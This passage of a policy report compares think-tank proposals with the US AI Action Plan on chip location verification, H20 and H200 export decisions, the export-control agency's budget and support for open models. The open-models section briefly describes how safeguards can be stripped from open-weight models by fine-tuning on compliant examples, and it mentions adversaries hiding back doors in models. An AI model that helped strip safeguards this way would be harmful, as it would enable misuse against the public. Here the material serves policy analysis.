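ARI concentrated on cloud services, asking the administration to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule and to link each country's access to chips to whether its cloud providers had to identify their customers. ARI and FAI also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing. These proposals address remote use of chips that never leave their approved location.

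### The case against tracking chips

Some groups instead wanted looser export controls. *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), summarizes the case its Center for Data Innovation made in response to the White House request. The Center favored a less restrictive export strategy that would strengthen America's market position, with targeted limits on adversaries. Location checks are compatible with that strategy and could even help make the restrictions more targeted.

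When Congress considered making the feature compulsory, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, strongly opposed the requirement. It argued that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could damage global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) reported that some policy experts also warned that a requirement would be difficult to carry out and could push America's trading partners toward foreign chips.

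The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. Clipper had a built-in way for the government to decrypt calls. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

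The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Clipper was meant to give officials access to private conversations, whereas a location check doesn't have to expose anything a customer is doing. But the check adds code that has to communicate with an outside server, and attackers could look for mistakes in that code. IFP's ban on back doors sets the right goal but can't guarantee engineers will meet it.

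DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. It objects to the government requiring this, because foreign buyers would then think that Washington controlled the chips. IFP's approach would reduce this problem but not remove it. Nobody would have to build the feature, but a buyer in Malaysia would still know that the American government had set the conditions for a larger order.

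Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." FAI responded by pointing to Chinese online advertisements for restricted Nvidia chips and to smuggling operations that officials had already caught. Huang's claim was hard to defend even then. The industry's better argument was that no one had yet shown location verification would work at scale.

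### What the plan says

The plan has two policy actions on enforcing AI chip controls. In the first, the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council are to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips aren't in "countries of concern".

In the second, Commerce is to start a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip export controls worldwide. They would follow developments in AI chips and try to identify every country through which the chips might be smuggled. This monitoring "could then be used" to expand end-use monitoring, in which officials check that exported goods are with the right buyer and used for the declared purpose. The plan gives priority to high-risk countries where BIS has no export control officer. It doesn't provide for more officers, although FAI had asked for a larger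 inspection force.

| Proposal | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher export limits for chips with location features | IFP | Exploration of the features, with no reward | Weakened |
| A trial as a condition of exports to suspected smuggling hubs | FAI | The same exploration, with no condition | Weakened |
| A feasibility study of location verification | IAPS, FAI | The same exploration, with industry | Adopted |
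| A central BIS chip registry | IAPS, FAI | Nothing | Left out |
| Intelligence support for BIS | IAPS, FAI | A joint effort by Commerce and intelligence officials | Adopted |
| A task force that also includes Justice, State and Homeland Security | IAPS | No role for those departments in the joint effort | Weakened |
| More inspectors abroad | FAI | Possible growth in end-use monitoring | Weakened |
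| Rewards for whistleblowers | IFP, IAPS, FAI | Nothing | Left out |
| Certified chip distributors | FAI | Nothing | Left out |
| A stronger or revised diffusion rule | ARI, IAPS | Nothing, after the administration had abandoned the rule | Contradicted |

The feasibility study counts as adopted because the plan calls for exploring location verification, and a study is one way to do that. The grade is generous, since the plan doesn't mention the delay-based method or require anyone to publish the results. FAI called the wording "a nod to location verification mechanisms", which is about right, given that FAI had also asked for a registry and a trial.

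IFP's proposal lost more, because the plan left out the reward, which was the proposal's main idea. Without a reward, a chipmaker has to weigh the cost of the feature against what customers will pay for it, and buyers in countries under suspicion may prefer chips that don't report their location. The reward would have fit in the plan's program to export American AI systems to allies. The White House said deals under that program must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", so officials could still make location features one of those requirements.

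### The rule behind the 1,700 chips

The administration had also announced, ten weeks before it published the plan, that it would rescind the diffusion rule. Commerce made the announcement on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters were due to start complying, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau would not enforce the rule in the meantime and was working on a replacement, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

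IFP's example was therefore out of date by July, but the smuggling problem remained. The LPP exception had mattered only because the rule would have required a license for larger orders. Without that requirement, a company in a country outside the earlier controls could place one large order instead of using 60 shell companies.

The decision also removed the basis for IFP's reward, because BIS can't offer to relax a limit it doesn't enforce. To use conditional controls, BIS would first have to impose new restrictions on countries like Malaysia, which the administration had just decided not to do in this form. The plan may have left out the reward for this reason, though it doesn't explain the omission. The withdrawal also removed the framework for FAI's trial.

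### From exploring to building

*Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (TimesLIVE, 2025) reported that, the day after the plan came out, officials had not decided how location verification would work or what it would cost. *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says* (Lee, Amin and Lun) reported in August that the government was looking at changes to both software and hardware. The Center for AI Safety, whose campaign arm supports compulsory verification, also said OSTP director Michael Kratsios had confirmed the work was under way.

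China objected almost immediately. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China has an obvious interest in discouraging a tool against smuggling, but the episode also showed that a seller can face suspicion before adding any tracking feature.

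In November federal prosecutors announced charges over a scheme to send chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. IFP and FAI had described this kind of route in March. A press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar* (2025), cited the case as a reason to require location verification. The case contradicts Huang's claim that there was no evidence of smuggling, though one case is weak evidence of how much smuggling occurs.

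Nvidia announced in December that it had developed its own location technology, which could meet some of the requirements Congress was considering. This weakened the industry's argument that the feature was unproven, although a tool for willing customers doesn't have to withstand the same attacks as one meant to catch smugglers. GeoComply, which checks users' locations for streaming and betting companies, was among the firms that publicly supported compulsory verification in June 2026, and it might expect to gain from it.

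Commerce has been slower to replace the diffusion rule. According to Tom's Hardware, it said in early 2026 that it would formalize a new approach to exporting AI chips and denied that it was reviving the old rule. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smuggling was still a serious problem.

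The Chip Security Act would make the plan's suggestion mandatory by requiring location verification within 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to consider the bill in March 2026, and supporters were still campaigning for it in June.

Location data has also become harder to interpret. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing to approve some chip sales to China case by case, so finding one of those chips in Shenzhen would no longer prove it was smuggled. Officials would have to match the chip to an approved sale, and the registry that IAPS and FAI proposed would have let them do that.

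## Chip sales to China and the export-control agency's budget

Location checks can expose smuggled chips, but they can't stop sales to China that the US government allows. In March 2025, the most important chip sold legally there was Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market. IFP and IAPS asked the government to restrict it. Officials did so in April, then reversed that decision in July. Around the same time, the White House published a plan that calls for strong export controls but sets no limit on chips like the H20. In 2026 the government made sales of the more powerful H200 possible as well, though by November Beijing was keeping most of them out.

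### Why memory matters for running a model

Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Running the finished model is called inference. Training depends mostly on how fast a chip can calculate, because the chip processes many pieces of text at once and does a lot of arithmetic with each number it reads from memory. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move from memory to its processor each second.

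A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In the simplest case, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. The top speed for a single answer is therefore roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

Suppose the model takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes (4,000 gigabytes) per second can read the model about 57 times a second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second. A chip with 1.6 terabytes per second can generate only 23, however fast it calculates, because its processor spends most of the time waiting for data. The difference is smaller on a busy service, since a chip can use each reading of the parameters for several customers' answers.

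In its submission, IFP gave two reasons why inference had become more important. New models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could improve their answers by using far more computing power to produce them. Developers had also begun to train new models partly on text written by existing ones. A chip that was poor at training could therefore still help a Chinese company build its next model.

### IFP's two-terabyte limit

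Export controls already covered Nvidia's H100 and separate sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in AI chips. They didn't cover a slower processor with that memory built in, such as the H20.

IFP wanted BIS to put the H20 in the same control category as the H100. It suggested restricting any chip designed or marketed for data centers if the chip is packaged with high-bandwidth memory and the total bandwidth is more than 2 terabytes per second. The bandwidths below come from IFP, and the speeds are calculated with the formula above.

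| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Top speed with a 70 GB model (tokens per second) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese chip, early 2025 | 1.6 | 23 | Below IFP's limit |
| A chip exactly at IFP's limit | 2.0 | 29 | At the limit |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 48 | Above it, and already under control |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 57 | Above it, and on legal sale in China |

IFP wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is almost exactly the difference in their memory bandwidth. IFP seems to have assumed that memory is always the bottleneck, so its figure probably overstates the H20's advantage on a service handling many requests at once.

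The limit was a little above the best Chinese chip, so American companies could have kept selling China any chip it could nearly match at home. This is sensible, because banning a chip that the buyer can replace locally costs money and achieves little. But officials would have had to raise the limit as Chinese chips improved, and IFP didn't suggest how often. A Chinese company could also have compensated for the limit by buying more chips, although at 1.9 terabytes per second each, it would have needed about twice as many to match the H20's total bandwidth.

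### Two conclusions from the same chip

IAPS also wanted controls on the H20 and its equivalents, and a review of whether some consumer graphics chips needed stricter treatment. It cited an estimate that AI companies use 60% to 80% of their computing power to serve customers. A Chinese developer short of chips would have to choose between serving customers and doing research. IAPS expected controls to affect customer services immediately and research only after a delay. It blamed DeepSeek's recent success on the weakness of the 2022 controls and advised the administration to continue with export controls.

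The Center for Data Innovation, the arm of ITIF that wanted a less restrictive export strategy, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Omaar (2025) agreed that AI was shifting toward inference and that the H20 could outperform the H100 at certain inference tasks, but she concluded from this that the controls weren't holding China back. Chinese companies were also making more of their own chips and had large stocks of older Nvidia A100s, which were still useful for inference. Meanwhile, American chipmakers were losing one of the world's largest AI markets, and American AI companies could be shut out of countries that built on Chinese equipment.

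Nvidia's accounts support her claim about the cost. For the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales, about a tenth of its revenue. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the government restricted the chip in April.

Her claim that controls speed up Chinese substitutes is harder to test. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has good reason to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money to improve. But Beijing set up the first of its large national chip funds in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips. The controls may have accelerated an effort that was already under way.

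Omaar asked BIS to tighten controls on what China needs to make its own chips, including memory from South Korea, chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan, and advanced packaging materials. This is compatible with selling China finished chips, since a country that can buy chips but not the means of making them stays dependent on its suppliers. But it conflicts with her doubts about enforcement, because parts and materials are at least as easy to smuggle as chips.

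### Money for BIS

New controls would achieve little if BIS couldn't enforce them. IFP described the bureau as short of money and staff and reliant on outdated technology. It cited a single shipment of smuggled AI chips worth almost twice the bureau's budget for enforcing export controls. BIS had requested an extra $32 million for fiscal year 2025, less than Nvidia earned from one day of H20 sales early that year.

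IFP wanted Congress to grant the budget request or find the money elsewhere. BIS could charge for some export licenses, for example through a modest fee for an exception that required it to review chip shipments one by one. A whistleblower fund, paid for out of fines, would follow a similar one at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress could also allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues a company that has broken the export rules and keeps a share of the penalty, as the False Claims Act already allows when a company defrauds the government.

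An agency that depends on license fees loses income when it bans a sale. Fines are unpredictable, so they suit a reward fund better than salaries. Private lawsuits would need few new officials, but weak claims could burden honest exporters. An ordinary appropriation avoids these problems, though BIS would have to compete for it every year.

All of this needed action by Congress, which the White House could have asked for but didn't. Experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) commented on the plan line by line in *Noteworthy* (2025), published the same day. Geoffrey Gertz welcomed closer work between BIS and the intelligence agencies, but thought the administration should keep pressing Congress for a larger BIS budget to pay for it.

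### The H20 decisions and the plan

IFP and IAPS got much of what they wanted on the H20. On April 9, 2025, 25 days after the comment period closed, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China. According to Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

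The April limit was looser than IFP's because it started at the H20's performance. It might not have covered a chip with 3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and slower connections than the H20's, but IFP's rule would have.

According to Fortune (2025), the administration signaled in July that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China. Fortune dated the change to late July, but it was public by July 23, when Gertz mentioned it in his comments on the plan.

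The plan doesn't mention the H20 or inference chips. The White House wrote that denying foreign adversaries access to advanced AI computing was a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". The government's actions that month suggested it did not support IFP's limit, although this statement could be read as support.

| Proposal | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
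| Controls on the H20 and similar chips | IFP, IAPS | No limit, while the government moved to reopen H20 sales | Contradicted |
| A review of consumer graphics chips | IAPS | Nothing | Left out |
| A larger BIS budget | IFP | New tasks for the bureau, but no money | Left out |
| License fees and private lawsuits | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
| Controls on chip components and packaging materials | Omaar | Controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Weakened |
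| American controls on any product that uses American technology | Omaar | A threat to use such controls if allies don't cooperate | Weakened |
| Priority for American companies' share of world markets | Omaar | A program to export American AI | Adopted |

### Chipmaking machines and allies

The plan is more specific about chipmaking machines, and calls for the Commerce Department to develop new controls on their sub-systems. The United States and its allies restrict sales of the main machines to China, but not of many of the sub-systems inside them, so a Chinese manufacturer could buy foreign parts and build its own machines.

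CNAS's Ruby Scanlon called this a logical next step but wanted the Commerce Department to first study which parts matter. China was spending $43 billion to develop its own extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips. She thought controls should focus on parts that efforts like this need and that only American and allied companies can supply. If a foreign competitor can sell a similar part, an American ban just moves the sale abroad and leaves the American company with less to spend on research.

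The plan therefore depends heavily on allies. Under it, they should adopt American controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies can't. If they backfill, the United States should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Emily Kilcrease, also of CNAS, warned that rules of this kind are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to get around. She preferred rewards, such as faster licenses for countries that cooperate.

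The H20 decision made it harder to persuade allies to restrict their own sales to China. Gertz said it had left many allies unsure what the American strategy was. A Dutch or Japanese official could fairly ask why a local company should give up sales of machine parts while Nvidia sold finished chips to China.

### Whether FAI anticipated the export packages

The plan also calls for Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack AI export packages", which would combine chips, models, software and applications. Federal agencies that finance exports and development would then help the chosen groups make deals abroad. In its response to the plan, FAI said these policies "echo" one of its papers.

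The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win, Part I* calls for "full-stack diffusion" of American AI, with joint support from federal agencies. It names the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency, all of which appear in the plan's policy action. The paper is undated, but it treats the AI diffusion rule as still in force, so it probably dates from before the administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

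However, the paper doesn't propose having industry consortia apply to Commerce with packages, and it leaves the details to a second part. It also called for export promotion to work alongside the diffusion rule by encouraging countries to improve their controls and move up to a better tier. The administration kept export promotion but dropped the tiers.

The main argument was that the first supplier may keep a customer for years, because data centers and government software are expensive to replace. When Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, removing it was expected to take seven years and cost $650 million. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the packages as a lesson from the same period, when Huawei often beat Western rivals by offering equipment, financing and support together.

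The paper also shows that the agencies had little experience. EXIM's program for competing with China had made only five deals on AI applications, worth $8 million in total, and none on high-performance computing. Fewer than four people worked on it full-time. The Development Finance Corporation had authorized $27 billion since 2019, but only one deal, for $300 million, involved computing infrastructure.

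Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order on the day the White House published the plan. Commerce opened its call for proposals on April 1, 2026, according to California Insider. NYU DRI's *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race* (2026) described the call as a shift from protecting American technology to deploying whole systems abroad. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that in June the White House wanted the Export-Import Bank to use some of its more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity to finance the export packages.

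That sum is a ceiling on lending, not a budget for AI, and borrowers have to repay the loans. In a separate analysis, IFP called the program's financial resources modest and doubted that the government had enough diplomats and technical experts to negotiate in every market. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) noted that the initiative was largely overlooked when the plan came out. It has still gone further than many of the plan's better-known items.

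### From the H20 to the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD could sell its MI325X, with the U.S. government receiving 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. That is more than the H20's bandwidth and three times that of the best Chinese chip in IFP's comparison. The H200 is also good at training, unlike the H20.

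BIS (2026) issued a rule on January 15 to carry this out. BIS had previously presumed it would deny licenses for such chips, but under the rule it considers applications case by case. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. BIS adopted the measure IFP had suggested, but set the threshold more than three times higher and used it to decide which chips companies could apply to sell.

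The rule has several conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarizes:

- A company can't ship more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships to American customers for use at home.
- The exports can't reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers must have export compliance procedures, including checks on their own customers.
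- An independent tester in the United States must verify each product's performance and security.

Officials justified the change with an argument close to Omaar's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also hoped that selling China an older chip while withholding Nvidia's newest would slow its efforts to replace American chips. Huawei's chips were still slower, but they were increasingly good enough to serve as replacements.

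The government collects its 25% as a tariff, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Tom's Hardware reported that the money goes to general federal revenue. IFP had wanted fees from chip exports to fund BIS, and the tariff shows that the government could raise such money when it chose to. Beijing was reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips during the detour, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

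### What reached China

American approval didn't lead to many sales at first. In March 2026, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* relayed reports that Beijing would allow the imports. Engadget later reported that the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had not delivered any because the companies had held back after guidance from their government.

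The best figure on actual sales comes from Nvidia. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That was about half what it had earned from the H20 in the quarter when the government restricted that chip. Hopper chips include the H200, but Nvidia didn't say how much of the total came from it. Kress added, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and didn't include any in its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

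Around 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the Chinese government, rather than the American one, kept these chips from their buyers.

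This weakens the argument that looser controls would win back the Chinese market, because Beijing limited imports after Washington loosened the controls. But Omaar could reply that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on Nvidia, and the sales figures can't show which explanation is right. IFP has little reason to be reassured by the figures either, because Beijing could let the stored chips in at any time and no American rule based on bandwidth would prevent it.

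### The rule of November 2026

In November the administration tightened controls on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An interim rule effective November 19 requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also need authorization if a data center starts renting them to such customers.

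The rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally rescinds the diffusion rule. BIS could now offer to relax a restriction in Malaysia or Singapore for chips with location features, as IFP had proposed, although the rule mainly rewards American ownership.

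BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS will still have to handle much of the resulting work, including license applications for five more countries and questions about who rents computing power in data centers around the world. The $32 million that IFP supported was for fiscal year 2025, before BIS had any of these duties.

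## Support for open models

Several think tanks and companies asked the government to encourage developers to release open models, which anyone can download for free, because these models help American businesses and researchers and spread American technology abroad. People in China can download them too, even though export controls limit which AI chips China can buy. The White House agreed to encourage open models, and left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan includes none of the measures IFP proposed: prizes for reliable models, free hosting, and an exception for models with dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 the administration reportedly exempted open models from its voluntary pre-release reviews.

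### Why groups wanted more open models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, or parameters, of an open-weight model, then run and change the model. Some developers also publish the training data and code. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in questions. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, declined to define "open-source AI" in its submission because engineers were still debating the term. It called a model open if its weights were public under a license that allowed research and commercial use.

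Private companies and academic bodies praised open-source AI in their responses, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). Cost was one reason, since a small company can adapt an open model for much less than it would pay to train its own. The AI Alliance argued that free models also push closed developers to lower their prices. CDT and CSET thought open models would help smaller firms enter the market, according to Just Security.

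Open models also give users more control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open models, adds in its *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) that an organization can run one on machines with no outside connection. Researchers can examine an open model's weights and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time.

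Other groups were more concerned about influence abroad. The R Street Institute argued that open source had helped China close the gap with the United States, and that if Washington restricted American systems, Chinese ones would replace them. IFP pointed out that governments and large organizations take a long time to choose a model, so they may keep the first one they pick. An adversary could hide a back door in that model or train it to promote an ideology. Since 2023, China has required its language models to align with the "core values of socialism".

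IFP also cited an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read code to find mistakes, so publishing weights gives outsiders less ability to check the product.

Some supporters also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that the United States needs a "strong, open ecosystem" of AI that reaches every sector. Nvidia sells the chips that many organizations in those sectors would use to run their models.

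### Why some releases are risky

If testers find a dangerous capability in an open model after thousands of people have copies of the weights, its developer can only ask them to stop using it, whereas the developer of a closed model can add a filter, retrain the model or stop selling it.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards more easily. Closed services usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to check questions and answers. Someone who downloads an open model's weights can leave out the filters and weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on examples where it complies.

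The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, warned in a 2024 report that such changes take much less money and skill than training a new model. They may also be hard to monitor unless whoever makes them publishes the altered model. NTIA wanted the government to set criteria for which powerful models should be tested before developers make their weights widely available.

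People also get around the safeguards of closed models, so an open model should be judged by how much danger its release adds. That danger is small if a model of similar ability is already available to download, but a release could give attackers something new if no comparable model is public. A single rule for all open models is therefore a poor way to handle the risk.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a rigorous risk assessment to determine how open a model should be. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

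### IFP's exception, prizes and free hosting

IFP supported open release except for models with "highly offense-favored capabilities in areas like cybersecurity and biotechnology", which it thought the country would have to keep from adversaries. A capability favors offense if it helps attackers more than defenders. A model that could design a more contagious virus in a day would favor offense, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. A model that finds software flaws is harder to classify, because a software company can use it to fix flaws before releasing a product, but attackers can also use it against a hospital, which may take months to install a fix.

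In its recommendations on open models, IFP didn't propose a test for the exception or name an agency to apply it. The AI Safety Institute would have been an obvious choice, since IFP wanted it to assess models for national-security risks.

IFP acknowledged that it is hard to help American open models without also helping foreign ones. In the month before its submission, people downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times from Hugging Face, and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. But most users can switch models easily, and a public dataset would also help Chinese developers. IFP therefore wanted policies that would make American models more reliable and get them into new applications first, to give customers a reason to stay.

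Among other measures, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed prize competitions, which federal agencies can already run under the America COMPETES Act of 2010. An agency announces a goal and pays only if someone reaches it, so a failed project costs the government little. The agency can limit the prize to Americans and encourage the winner to publish the model. As examples, IFP cited the Vesuvius Challenge, which led to an open model that reads carbonized ancient scrolls from scans, and the ARC Prize, which offered $1 million for the first open model to show human-level abstract reasoning.

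Some of the federal prizes would reward models for scientific work such as drug discovery. Others would reward general-purpose models that are highly reliable, are hard to misuse even after release, and come with "positive proof that they have no back doors". The last condition is very demanding because contestants would first have to invent the reliable detection method that IFP said was missing. A prize suits this sort of problem because officials don't have to guess who will solve it, but it favors rich companies because contestants have to pay for the research in advance.

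IFP also proposed hosting American open models on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Hosting is expensive because the chips have to keep running even when nobody is using the model. If a model needs eight chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, running them all year costs about $175,000. Each answer then costs about 48 cents at 1,000 questions a day, or about half a cent at 100,000 a day if the chips can handle that many.

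The Institute for Progress wanted the National AI Research Resource, in partnership with industry, to offer free or subsidized model hosting to American researchers, start-ups and small companies. A university team's specialized model may never attract enough users to bring down the cost of running it, but a shared facility could run many such models on the same chips. An organization with sensitive data could try a model there before installing it on its own machines.

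### What the other supporters wanted

FAI wanted the government to change its purchasing rules to promote open-source AI and reduce the compliance burdens that benefit large technology companies. It also recommended "open source diplomacy" abroad.

The AI Alliance asked the administration to tell agencies not to prefer proprietary models when purchasing AI, which would treat open and closed models equally. It also wanted guidelines that prioritized open models whenever feasible, which would favor open models. An open model might suit an agency that only needs to sort documents, but a fixed preference could leave another agency with a weaker product. The Alliance also opposed export controls on open models and supported the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent.

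R Street mainly asked for regulatory restraint, arguing that burdensome AI rules harm open-source systems more than closed ones. This is plausible because a company that runs a closed model can monitor how customers use it and pay for compliance staff, while a small team that publishes its weights may be unable to do either.

The three Stanford centers that responded jointly took a position closer to IFP's. They opposed broad restrictions but supported targeted safeguards against misuse. They also wanted federal money for research on secure ways to share models, and technical benchmarks for responsible openness. Such benchmarks could have helped officials decide which models fell under IFP's exception.

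Hugging Face asked for public research infrastructure and support for smaller, more efficient models. To show that open models could compete, it said its own OlympicCoder, with only 7 billion parameters, had outperformed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on complex coding tasks, though this doesn't show that OlympicCoder equals a frontier model overall. Ai2 (2025), a nonprofit research institute that publishes its models' training data as well as their weights, wanted the government to fund several types of institution to build "a truly open ecosystem".

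### Conditions before release

The safety-oriented groups proposed few limits on open release. ARI didn't discuss open models, but its proposal to make weapons safeguards a condition of federal contracts could have affected them. Developers of highly capable open models would have struggled to meet that condition, since users can remove the safeguards. They might have had to take the dangerous knowledge out of their models or give up the contracts.

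IAPS supported voluntary tests but proposed no conditions for publishing model weights. It also asked for strict security standards to protect weights from theft. These standards only make sense for closed models, because anyone can download weights that a developer has published.

Van Beek made the most restrictive proposal aimed specifically at open release. He wanted export controls on the most dangerous frontier models, with no exception for open source. NIST would decide which models to cover, using threat assessments from the intelligence agencies and considering whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists develop weapons. In practice, the controls would stop developers from publishing these models at all, because people in any country could download them.

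He also wanted large clusters of chips that run these models to need a license, which authorized servers would renew regularly and without which the chips would stop working. This would give the government some control over a dangerous model even after its weights had leaked, but only on chips with this feature.

Van Beek and IFP both worried mainly about models with cyber and biological capabilities, and accepted that most models could stay open. But Van Beek proposed criteria, an agency and legal force, whereas IFP only stated the principle. ControlAI's proposed training license would have covered far more models, because it applied to any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, whether or not the model was dangerous.

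### The plan's five actions

In the plan, the White House gave many of the same reasons for supporting open models as the submissions had. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organizations can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It added that open models could become global standards in some areas and therefore have "geostrategic value".

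Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* describes the plan's support for open models as a shift in federal policy. It says Biden's AI order barely mentioned open models, except by including them among the models that needed testing before release if trained with more than 10^26 operations. FAI accused the Biden administration of "hostility" to open models. This is too strong, since Interconnects considered NTIA's 2024 report far more positive than the order, and R Street described the Biden administration as supportive.

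The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted the plan's section on open models, but only the last of that section's five policy actions mentions them.

The first action is to improve the financial market for computing power, because cloud companies often require long contracts that academics and many start-ups can't afford. For example, a university team that needs 64 chips for three weeks at $2.50 per chip-hour would pay about $81,000, but a required one-year contract at the same rate would cost $1.4 million.

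The White House compared computing power to commodities, which trade on spot and forward markets. A team could buy three weeks of computing at the current spot price, or use a forward contract to agree in spring on a price for computing it would use in autumn. Such markets work best for standard goods, but computing clusters can differ in chips, network speed and security. NIST, which is to work on this with OSTP, the NAIRR pilot and industry, could help by defining a standard unit of computing. Cheaper short-term computing would help developers of closed models as much as developers of open ones.

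The second and third actions concern NAIRR. The government is to work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software. It is also to lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable" operation that can serve more researchers and teachers. Neither action includes funding or a request that Congress make NAIRR permanent.

Under the fourth action, OSTP is to publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal investment. The action confirmed work under way since April. FAI listed the strategic plan among the parts of the AI Action Plan still to come.

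The fifth action has NTIA bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Meetings could help a small manufacturer choose a model, but the company would still have to pay for the hardware and staff to run it. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarizes the section as support for "open-source AI use". That summary is accurate because the actions do more to help people use open models than to get Americans to build them.

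| Proposal | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
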